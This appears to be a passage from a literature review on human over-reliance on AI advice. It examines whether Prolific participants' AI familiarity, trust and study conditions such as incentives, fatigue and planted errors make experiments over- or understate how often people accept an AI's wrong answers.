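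Researchers can get the wrong answer even if their sample has the same average familiarity as the public. If half the public scored 0 and half scored 0.8, the average score would be 0.4 and people would switch about 20% of the time. In a sample where everyone scored 0.4, people would switch 25% of the time. Researchers would need to match the spread of familiarity as well as its average. They could also miss the relationship entirely if they modeled familiarity with a single straight-line term, because a rise on one side of the peak can cancel a fall on the other.

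This evidence suggests that the possible error is fairly small. Across the range of overall index scores that Horowitz and Kahn observed, predicted switching varied by about five percentage points at most. The AI contradicted the respondent's first answer in about half of the rounds, and people presumably seldom abandoned an answer that it had confirmed. In the rounds where it contradicted them, the difference would therefore be about ten points. The difference associated with having heard about AI could be twice as large.

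### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it. When the researchers asked 301 Prolific participants to predict the relationship, 64% expected the reverse. The researchers tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which avoids relying on people who overestimate what they know.

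In one study, 1,006 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as creating a recipe or recommending what to do on a date. Preference for AI was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale for each extra correct answer on the 25-question test. On average, the preference of people with 20 correct answers would be one point lower than that of people with 10.

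The link was much weaker in a study of 1,000 people on Prolific, which used a 17-question test and asked about general readiness to adopt AI. For each additional correct answer, readiness was only 0.04 points lower on a seven-point scale (p = .024). The two studies used different tests and outcomes, so the weaker link may have nothing to do with Prolific.

Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more likely to say it seemed magical and filled them with awe, and that these feelings statistically accounted for their greater enthusiasm. But on Prolific, people who knew less also rated AI as less capable and feared it more. Someone can be keen to try a chatbot without believing its answers are correct, so these results do not show that people who know less would accept more of its mistakes.

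The type of task matters too. In another study, 1,006 members of a market research panel rated tasks that either seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, or did not, such as fact-checking for a news outlet. People who knew less about AI were keener on it than people who knew more for the first type of task, but less keen for the second. Most experiments on over-reliance use questions with a definite right answer, which are closer to fact-checking than to writing an opinion piece. If willingness to use AI affects over-reliance in these experiments, people who know more about AI might follow it more.

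The panel members averaged 10.0 correct answers on the 17-question test and the Prolific participants averaged 12.6, so Prolific users may be unusual in their knowledge of AI as well as their use of it. The panel members were older and mostly women, which may explain part of the gap.

People who use AI often do not necessarily understand it well. In a study of 401 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, those who scored lower on the knowledge test reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. Frequent users also tended to score lower on general knowledge. In a probability sample of Americans, however, Angrisani and colleagues found that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to use language models.

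Several things could explain the difference. Mechanical Turk workers are a particular group, and Tully and colleagues asked about five kinds of tool, including image generators and health apps. People who answer carelessly could also create a false link between tool use and low scores, since they would fail the test and might claim to use tools that most people rarely use. Whatever the explanation, researchers can't assume that a sample of frequent users is knowledgeable.

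### Knowledge of AI and confidence in the result

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans on Prolific 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. ChatGPT was open next to each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. On average, they got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5. People who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5, and ChatGPT on its own got 13.7.

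At the end, participants rated their own AI literacy on three scales. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more (r = 0.21), but did no better on the problems (r = −0.06). The first correlation is weak, as the ratings account for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Higher ratings on the other two scales, for judging AI critically and for using it in practice, went with greater confidence but not with significantly greater overestimation. Higher ratings did not go with a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on any of the three scales.

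Fernandes and colleagues did not report how often participants accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers. Participants with more technical understanding did not get more problems right, so we can infer only that they either caught no more of ChatGPT's errors or lost the benefit by rejecting more of its correct answers.

The result on overestimation is harder to interpret because participants rated their own understanding of AI. People who generally think highly of themselves may claim both a good understanding of AI and a good score. In the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, people's ratings of their knowledge of plants and animals similarly followed their confidence more closely than their accuracy. A knowledge test like the one Tully and colleagues used might show that people who actually understand AI judge their own scores well.

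### What users do with a chatbot's errors

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem. An experienced user might be more inclined to challenge an answer, but doing so is not always an effective check.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why. Its 77 participants ranked objects by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers made the chatbot give a wrong ranking, include 11 errors in its summaries and 20 in its travel advice, and defend its errors when questioned. They measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in participants' summaries and travel plans, and as how much worse participants ranked the objects with the chatbot than without it.

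A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. In the trip-planning task, people with higher over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those with lower over-reliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. People with lower over-reliance also tended to read the task carefully before starting, and some had their own outline before consulting the chatbot.

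In the ranking task, nine people with high over-reliance paused, apparently in doubt, and then asked the chatbot more questions. Some participants said they had discussed their disagreements with it, and one said it had convinced them. They had noticed a possible problem but asked the chatbot that made the error to resolve it. The task did not allow web searches, and a chatbot outside an experiment might have corrected itself, so the result may exaggerate the danger. It still suggests that learning to question a chatbot protects people less than learning to check its answers elsewhere.

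Liu and colleagues recorded familiarity and frequency of use but report no analysis of whether either correlated with over-reliance. With 77 people, such an analysis would miss a correlation as small as the 0.21 that Fernandes and colleagues found for overestimation more than half the time. Participants were also mostly young and used chatbots fairly often, so the study could show little about how people without experience respond.

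### Do the definitions explain the conflict?

Horowitz and Kahn found that switching first rises with AI background, while Tully and colleagues found that enthusiasm for AI mostly falls with knowledge. Part of the difference is that Horowitz and Kahn recorded how people responded to advice already on the screen, whereas Tully and colleagues mostly asked whether people wanted AI to do a task. The studies also measured different traits, since two fifths of Horowitz and Kahn's background index measured only whether people had heard about AI. When they used the quiz questions alone, switching rose by three points and then fell by nine, which is closer to the steady decline that Tully and colleagues found.

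The difference between tested and self-rated knowledge may explain another apparent conflict. Zhou and colleagues gave participants a two-question test and found that those who knew least about language models trusted them most. Fernandes and colleagues found overestimation among people who said they knew a lot. Both results would make sense if people become more cautious when they know more, but less cautious when they only believe they do.

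Definitions do not explain everything, however, because switching rose and then fell on all three of Horowitz and Kahn's measures, so the pattern did not come simply from merging them. People may become comfortable with AI before they have seen many of its mistakes, which could explain the pattern. Testing this would require measuring people's experience with AI errors, which none of these four studies did. A daily user who has caught dozens of errors and one who has never noticed any would get the same score on a question about frequency of use.

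All of these studies also compared people who differ in many other ways. Experiments that teach some participants about AI and not others avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Students can get better at deciding when and how to use a chatbot without getting better at recognising a wrong answer.

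Researchers who use Prolific could learn more by replacing the single familiarity question with several. They could ask on how many of the past seven days a person used a language model, set a short knowledge test, and ask when the person last found an error and how they discovered it. They could then compare how often people with little, moderate and extensive experience accept wrong answers. This would show whether people with moderate experience accept them most often, provided the sample includes enough people who have hardly used a chatbot, the group Prolific is least likely to supply.

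## Trust in automation: when does an attitude change what people accept?

People who are familiar with chatbots often trust them, but a daily user may still check every line a chatbot writes, and a newcomer may believe all of it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could be harmed.

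Trust is an attitude that guides reliance indirectly but does not fully determine it. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and the person may or may not act on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic control and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See describe a cruise ship, the Royal Majesty, that drifted off course for 24 hours because the crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Calibration can differ between functions of the same system, so a person may be right to trust a chatbot's grammar but not its dates.

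### Three kinds of trust

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) summarises three kinds of trust that Hoff and Bashir distinguished in 2015. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in any context, and it varies with age and culture. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the risks, and the person's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. Someone who generally trusts machines may not trust a chatbot with a tax return, because a mistake would be costly, but may trust it with recipes because its last ten turned out well.

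Recruitment through Prolific can affect participants' dispositional trust and any learned trust they bring from using ChatGPT at home. Much of their remaining trust comes from the experiment's task, its warnings and the errors they are able to discover.

### What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) includes an adapted questionnaire with the statement "I usually tend to trust automated systems", which is about a person's general disposition. Another statement, that the system is competent at the tasks it was designed for, is about one particular system, so averaging the two responses would mix different kinds of trust.

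Some questionnaires also mix trust with familiarity. The adapted scale in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) counts "I am familiar with the explanation" as a sign of trust. It treats agreeing that one has to be careful with the explanation as a sign of mistrust, although a careful user may trust a system to the right degree. If Prolific participants score higher than the public on such a scale, part of the gap may reflect their greater experience with AI.

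Shorter measures avoid some of these problems. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues tested a 12-item trust scale on current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on AI, though someone who intends to rely on a system may still reject its answer.

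In *Authorship Drift* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues asked 302 Prolific participants to write an essay with a chatbot and, after every exchange, answer a single question rating their trust in it from 1 to 7. Trust generally rose as they wrote, while confidence in their own ability fell. But 19.2% said that giving the ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices, so measuring trust can change the behaviour that trust is meant to explain.

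People's general trust in machines only weakly predicts their trust in a particular system. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.22 between people's propensity to trust and their trust in the AI they had just used, and no significant correlation between propensity and reliance. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined results from 120 studies and found a similar correlation of 0.25 between propensity to trust and trust in AI. A favourable attitude to technology correlated more strongly with trust in AI, at 0.65, though with a wide margin of error (0.37 to 0.93). Even if a survey showed that Prolific participants are unusually trusting by nature, we could therefore infer little about how much they trust the chatbot in an experiment.

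### What extra trust does to right and wrong advice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people answer two-option questions and then see an AI's advice. Neither can tell good advice from bad, so how often they switch to the AI's answer when it disagrees with them doesn't depend on whether it is right. The less trusting person switches 30% of the time and the more trusting person 60%.

| When the AI disagrees | Less trusting | More trusting |
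|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 30% | 60% |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 70% | 40% |
| Right final answers, if the AI is right in 70% of disagreements | 42% | 54% |
| Right final answers, if the AI is right in 30% of disagreements | 58% | 46% |

Extra trust raises over-reliance by 30 points and lowers under-reliance by 30 points. Whether it also raises accuracy depends on a, the share of disagreements in which the AI is right:

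change in accuracy = rise in acceptance × (2a − 1)

The change in accuracy is positive when a, the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, is above one half, and negative when it is below. This share can differ greatly from the AI's overall accuracy. Take an AI that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently of its users. When it disagrees with a novice who is right 60% of the time, the AI is right in 86% of cases. When it disagrees with an expert who is right 95% of the time, the AI is right in only 32%, so the same increase in trust that would help the novice would harm the expert.

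Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that people accept more of an AI's advice, both right and wrong, when they trust it more. They recruited people with degrees to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients, all through Prolific. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's advice and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

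Those figures come from only 20 doctors, and they combine differences between doctors with changes in each doctor's trust over time. A doctor who was sceptical throughout would account for many of the low-trust decisions. The figures therefore do not show how much over-reliance would differ in a more trusting group of doctors.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested an interface that gave reasons why the AI might be wrong only when a participant's trust was above 8. In those moments, over-reliance fell by 10% to 23%. The interface's average benefit depends on how often people reach that level of trust, so an experiment on Prolific will overstate the benefit to the public if Prolific participants reach it more often.

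Trust might also make people examine a case less carefully, which would make them worse at telling right advice from wrong. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* describes an experiment in which 295 people judged whether faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was right half the time. When the guidance was labelled as AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. This doesn't show that they looked less carefully, because following guidance that is no better than chance makes anyone's judgements worse.

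### How an assistant's track record changes reliance

Trust learned from experience should protect people if they come to rely less on an assistant that keeps making mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

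In most conditions the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. It built a track record over the first four questions. A "helpful" assistant argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" one half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer.

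| Participants who talked to a language model | Told the right answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: 106 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: 97 students | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4: 140 people on Prolific | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

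In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 1, participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and they followed the helpful assistant more than the unhelpful one. Still, 61% adopted the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers had chosen the final question from those the participant felt least sure about, which made persuasion easier.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure without telling students the right answers, and the track record made no difference. The researchers ran the two experiments at different times, so the students might also have differed. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning students to receive feedback or not.

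Experiment 3 also provides the clearest measure of over-reliance. The final question was the one each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The results therefore measure s, the share of right first answers that people abandon for wrong advice. With feedback, students abandoned their answer 67% of the time for the helpful assistant and 21% for the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .351).

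Feedback lowered over-reliance on the unhelpful assistant from 48% to 21%, but raised it on the helpful one from 38% to 67%. Students who had seen the helpful assistant proved right four times were easier to mislead when it then gave a wrong answer.

Other students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a message naming an answer. When they got feedback, 25% followed a source that had been right, compared with 6% for a source that had been wrong. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive overall, but people could learn from a source's track record without a conversation.

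### Learned trust outside the laboratory

People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, and many never find out whether the answer was right. A programmer may see an error in a chatbot's code within seconds, when the program fails. Someone who follows its advice on diet or a career may wait years for a result that has many other causes, and someone who asks about a friend's motives may never learn what they were.

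People's initial trust matters more when they get no feedback. In Experiment 4, when participants disagreed with the language model on the first question, before it had any track record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Most of the answers the advisers argued for on that question were true, so the 83% figure doesn't measure over-reliance. But it suggests that trust in language models starts high, and Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose it mostly through evidence of mistakes.

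If Prolific participants start with more trust in AI than the public does, the difference could persist in tasks without feedback and shrink in tasks where people quickly notice errors. Kim and colleagues gave no feedback in their experiment on chatbot answers, so their participants had little chance to adjust their trust.

But five short conversations are a limited test of learning. A person who uses a chatbot for months may catch errors by accident, hear about them from coworkers, or notice that it contradicts itself. Jones and colleagues also told the assistants to persuade, using false information if necessary. An ordinary chatbot's mistakes are unintentional and may be easier to resist.

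Experiments 1 to 3 used students at one American university (average age about 21), and Experiment 4 used Americans on Prolific (average age 37). The helpful assistant persuaded 67% of students in Experiment 3 and 90% of participants in Experiment 4. But half of the participants in Experiment 4 had started with the wrong answer to the final question, so the assistant was often correcting a mistake. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people on Prolific are more trusting.

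Jones and colleagues also replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, with GPT-5, and dropped the six questions on which the assistant had most often backed down. GPT-4.5 had abandoned its position in 8.1% of conversations in Experiment 3, while GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. Any of these changes could have raised the figure, regardless of who took part.

Experiment 4 had no group without feedback, so it cannot show whether people on Prolific would also ignore a track record that nobody had confirmed for them. With feedback, both the students and the Prolific participants followed a language model more after it had proved reliable. This makes the direction of the effect more likely to hold for other adults, but it gives no estimate of how the size differs between populations.

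### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Patton reviewed human-factors studies that had measured both people's stated trust in an automated system and how often they used it or followed its advice. The average correlation between trust and reliance across people was about 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but these extremes came from samples of 18 and 6 people. None of the studies was published after 2022, so they offer little direct evidence about chatbots.

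*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, similarly concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. It also found that in experiments that made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. An interface that clearly improves trust ratings may therefore have a much smaller effect on behaviour.

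There is no comparable pooled estimate for modern AI. Yu found that researchers had mostly studied what makes people trust AI, and that most consequences of trust had only one or two results to combine.

Srinivasan and Thomason report much stronger correlations between trust and over-reliance, from 0.50 to 0.78, but they grouped decisions by trust rating and compared the average behaviour at each rating. Suppose people accept 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of wrong advice at five equally common levels of trust. The five averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. Across individual decisions, the correlation is only 0.14, because at every level some people accept the advice and others reject it. Patton's correlations are across individual people, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other.

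Several recent studies show that attitudes can change without a matching change in behaviour. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues gave 26 researchers an interface that matched each claim in a chatbot's answer to evidence in scientific papers. Participants trusted the chatbot less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of its text when editing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest this was because participants wanted to avoid a mentally demanding task. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* likewise found that, across a set of earlier studies, drops in stated trust did not consistently bring matching drops in reliance.

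In Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues, 61% of the students followed the unhelpful assistant on the final question, but afterwards the students rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because social barriers discouraged them from asking the experts.

People can also trust one adviser more than another without acting differently, because both give the same advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked Prolific participants how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT rated their adviser almost a full standard deviation more trustworthy than those who talked to another person rated theirs. Average donations were £25.80 and £28.30,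 a difference that was not statistically significant. But when advisers suggested a sum, both kinds suggested about £36 on average, so participants who trusted their adviser more had little reason to donate a different amount. The task also had no right answer, so it did not measure over-reliance.

Self-confidence helps explain why trust alone predicts so little. Someone who trusts a chatbot but trusts their own judgement more may still ignore it. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. Most of the Prolific participants in the British survey by Enock and Margetts rated their digital skills highly. If such people trust AI more than the public does but also have more confidence in themselves, the two differences could partly offset each other.

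*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a survey of people who use generative AI at work. The 319 respondents, whose jobs mainly involve handling information, gave 936 examples of how they used it. Greater confidence in the AI was associated with less self-reported critical thinking, and greater self-confidence with more. The survey did not measure whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. People may also think less critically about a task because it is easy or because the AI does it well.

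### Does a weak link make differences in trust unimportant?

If stated trust barely predicts reliance, it might not matter that Prolific participants are more trusting than the public. A rough calculation supports this objection:

expected gap in reliance = correlation × gap in trust × spread of reliance

The expected gap in reliance is the correlation between trust and acceptance, multiplied by the gap in trust in standard deviations and by the standard deviation of people's acceptance rates. If Prolific participants are half a standard deviation more trusting than the public, acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the correlation is 0.15, the expected gap is 0.15 × 0.5 × 25, or about two points. That is small compared with the ten-point drop in over-reliance that Kim and colleagues found when a chatbot added sources to its bare answers.

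Random error in trust questionnaires is unlikely by itself to hide a large difference in reliance between two big groups. People do misread statements, answer carelessly or choose different numbers for the same feeling. If these errors make up half of the variation in trust scores, reliance actually rises twice as steeply with trust as the scores suggest. But the errors largely cancel out in each group's average, so the gap in trust between the groups stays the same. The expected gap in reliance therefore doubles to about four points.

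A more serious problem is that many questionnaires measure the wrong kind of trust. General trust in machines is only weakly related to trust in a particular system, and over-reliance depends on what someone thinks of a specific chatbot's answer to a specific question. When Srinivasan and Thomason asked doctors how much they trusted the AI just before each new problem, acceptance of wrong diagnoses differed by 18 points between high and lower trust. Some of that difference may come from differences between the doctors, but the result shows that a specific, recent rating can be much more informative than a general one.

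Prolific samples may also contain too few distrustful people to show how trust affects reliance. Park and colleagues, for example, accepted only people who had used a language model in the past month, which excludes people who avoid chatbots because they distrust them. If reliance changes little between moderate and high trust but falls sharply among people who distrust AI, a sample of chatbot users could show almost no link between trust and reliance, yet still overstate how often the whole public accepts wrong answers.

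## What comes from the study setting and not from the participants

A nurse who takes part in a Prolific study might accept an AI's wrong answer about a drug, yet check the same answer at work. The nurse's knowledge, familiarity with chatbots and trust in automation are the same in both places. But at work a mistake could harm a patient, and the nurse can consult colleagues and reference books. If Prolific participants accept more wrong answers than hospital staff do on the ward, the study setting may be the cause, in which case recruiting different people would not remove the gap.

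### Stakes and bonuses

Participants on a fixed fee earn the same whether they are right or wrong, and they finish sooner if they accept whatever the AI suggests. Over-reliance should therefore be higher than in decisions that matter to the person making them. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowdworkers, published up to November 2023. In 41 of them the researchers mentioned only a base payment, and in 52 they mentioned a bonus. They discussed how payment might have affected the results in only 12.

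Paying people more for correct answers can reduce their over-reliance on AI. In one experiment from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022), 114 people solved difficult mazes with an AI's suggested answers. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They over-relied less at the 50-cent rate. Differences between people can't explain this, because the same people worked at both rates.

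*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of financial stakes on Prolific participants, using questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could decline to answer. In the last of five experiments, 853 people saw six questions, either without AI advice or with an AI's wrong answer on the screen. Some gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

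| | Nothing at stake | 10 cents at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no AI | 27% | 27% |
| Right answers, wrong AI advice | 7% | 14% |
| Declined to answer, no AI | 35% | 39% |
| Declined to answer, wrong AI advice | 1% | 7% |

If we take p from the group without AI, then s, the share of right answers lost to the wrong advice, was about 74% with nothing at stake and 48% with money at stake. The stakes reduced the loss, but it was still large, even though participants could gain or lose up to 60 cents on top of a base fee of only £0.30.

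In other experiments, higher stakes did not reduce over-reliance. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Of the 85 people in the analysis, 40 received fixed pay. The researchers told the other 45 that each mistake would take 80 cents from a possible $2 bonus on half of the reviews and 10 cents from a possible $1 bonus on the rest.

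High stakes reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. People with 80 cents at risk corrected more of their wrong first answers after good advice than people on fixed pay did (p = .008), but they were no better at keeping their right answers after bad advice (p = .995). People with 10 cents at risk were worse at this than people on fixed pay (p = .013).

The task may have been too hard for a bonus to help. Final accuracy was 48% on fixed pay and 49% with a bonus, about what guessing would achieve, and people who can't tell a fake review from a real one have little chance of spotting the AI's errors by trying harder. Haduong and Smith also rejected about 75% of submissions, for reasons such as inattention and the use of AI in written answers, so the remaining participants were a small, selected group.

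In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found more over-reliance when more was at stake. On Prolific, 52 people diagnosed a fictitious bone disease in computer-generated creatures. Some could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild, while others could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The high-stakes group took longer over each decision with AI support, yet accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses and was no more accurate overall. Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. The sample was small, and the study changed the bonus and the severity of the disease together, so their effects can't be separated.

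A fixed fee probably makes Prolific studies overstate over-reliance on questions that people could check or work out, such as the route through a maze. There is little evidence that it does so on questions they couldn't, such as a judgment about an unfamiliar disease, where extra effort helps much less. Low stakes are also sometimes realistic, since someone who asks a chatbot to settle an argument about a film has nothing to lose either.

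### First answers and the chance to check

Participants also answer questions they did not choose and may not care about. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, warn that showing advice together with the question can artificially inflate over-reliance, because participants have little reason to think about the question themselves. They had 400 people answer each question before seeing a language model's advice, and offered a bonus of up to 20% of total pay.

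Participants who must give their own answer before seeing the AI's are like a student who solves a problem and then checks the solution with ChatGPT. But many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer and don't want to work one out. An experiment that requires a first answer would probably understate their over-reliance.

Rules against outside help should increase over-reliance. Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web, so those who would normally look up a doubtful claim couldn't do so within the rules. But the rule might have made little difference to most participants, because most never opened even the sources that the AI supplied.

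### Long runs of similar questions

In many experiments, participants make the same kind of decision dozens of times. If they get tired or bored, they may check the AI's answers less and accept more of its errors towards the end. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* with 47 people recruited through university mailing lists and a research website. Participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. The AI was wrong once in every block of five biographies, and the blocks came in random order, so later blocks were not systematically harder.

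In the group that did all 50 biographies in one session, the fitted line for over-reliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the tenth. The time spent on each biography fell from roughly 24 seconds to 10. A single average for the whole session would hide this change.

Zhang and colleagues also had some participants do the blocks in ten separate sessions, at least an hour apart. If fatigue caused the rise, short sessions should have prevented it. Overall, over-reliance was no lower than in the single long session. Over the ten sessions, it fell slightly among people who saw no explanations but rose among those who saw them. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome. People may also come to trust an AI that is usually right, which would happen outside a study too.

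Long runs should therefore raise measured over-reliance, by an uncertain amount that depends on the study. At the rate in the single-session group, over-reliance would rise by only about two percentage points over the eight questions in Kim and colleagues' study. Some target populations also work through long runs, such as radiologists, who may read dozens of similar scans in a shift. A long experiment could resemble their work better than a short one.

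### Errors planted more often than usual

Researchers include many AI errors in their studies because rare errors would give them too little data. If an AI were wrong on 2% of questions, three participants who answered 16 questions each would, on average, see about one error between them. Haduong and Smith trained a model that was right 86% of the time, then selected reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, almost all of the AI's answers were wrong.

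Frequent errors should lower measured over-reliance if participants notice them. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI's bad record clearly reduced reliance only when participants learned the right answers. Many Prolific experiments give no such feedback, so participants may not realise that the AI is wrong half the time.

Hard questions make errors even less noticeable. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites research by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people thought a model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as easy than on tasks described as difficult or impossible.

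How often researchers make the AI wrong also affects how serious over-reliance looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is wrong on half the questions in an experiment, and that wary participants accept 60% of its errors. At home, their chatbot is wrong on 5% of questions, and they accept 80% of its errors because they rarely see one. The experiment understates the share of errors they accept at home by 20 percentage points, but participants accept a wrong answer on 30% of all questions in the experiment and only 4% at home.

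The errors in a study can also differ in kind from those a real AI makes. Raees and Papangelis found that about seven of the 22 papers in their review used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Errors that a researcher invents may be more or less convincing than those a chatbot would make. Haduong and Smith avoided this problem by using real errors from their model and changing only how often people saw them.

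### Knowing that it is a test

People in a study know that someone will examine their answers, so they may check the AI's answers more carefully than they would outside a study, especially if the instructions warn that the AI can be wrong. This would lower measured over-reliance. But they may also assume that the researcher wants to see them use the AI, which would raise measured over-reliance.

There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset* (2024) cites a 2007 finding by Levitt and List that laboratory experiments can exaggerate how much people act to benefit others. Studies may also exaggerate how carefully people check AI output, since participants might want to look conscientious, but checking is a different behaviour from helping others.

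Taking part in person may affect behavior more than knowing about the research. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) describes an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers. Online participants often browsed other websites during the survey, but the students did not. Prolific participants, alone at their own computers, may therefore behave more naturally than people in a laboratory, although the students also differed from the online participants in other ways.

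Employers could test for over-reliance during ordinary work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills that change whether the AI or the person has the better answer, to see whether people still follow the AI. If staff knew that drills took place but not when, a wrong answer would not look like part of a test. The employer would have to catch any error before it caused harm.

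### Participants who secretly use a chatbot

Participants may also consult a chatbot of their own, separate from the researcher's AI, without telling anyone. The researcher then doesn't know what advice they received.

Veselovsky and colleagues, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts and did not mention chatbots. A program trained to recognise machine-written summaries flagged about a third of the workers' summaries. It flagged 55% of those from people who had copied or pasted text and 9% of the others, which suggests that it was detecting real chatbot use. But the researchers had chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a language model, so the share of machine-written work is probably lower in most experiments on over-reliance.

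In a second study with 720 people, estimated use of language models was 27.6% without restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked participants not to use them and showed the text as an image. Asking people to write "in your own words" had no significant effect. Confessions were also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of having used a model admitted it.

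In Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey of Prolific users, a similar share, nearly a third, said they had used AI in their survey work, but this counts any use rather than use in one particular study. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that fewer than 10% used it very frequently and that the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Someone who uses AI to polish a written comment might still answer a multiple-choice question without it.

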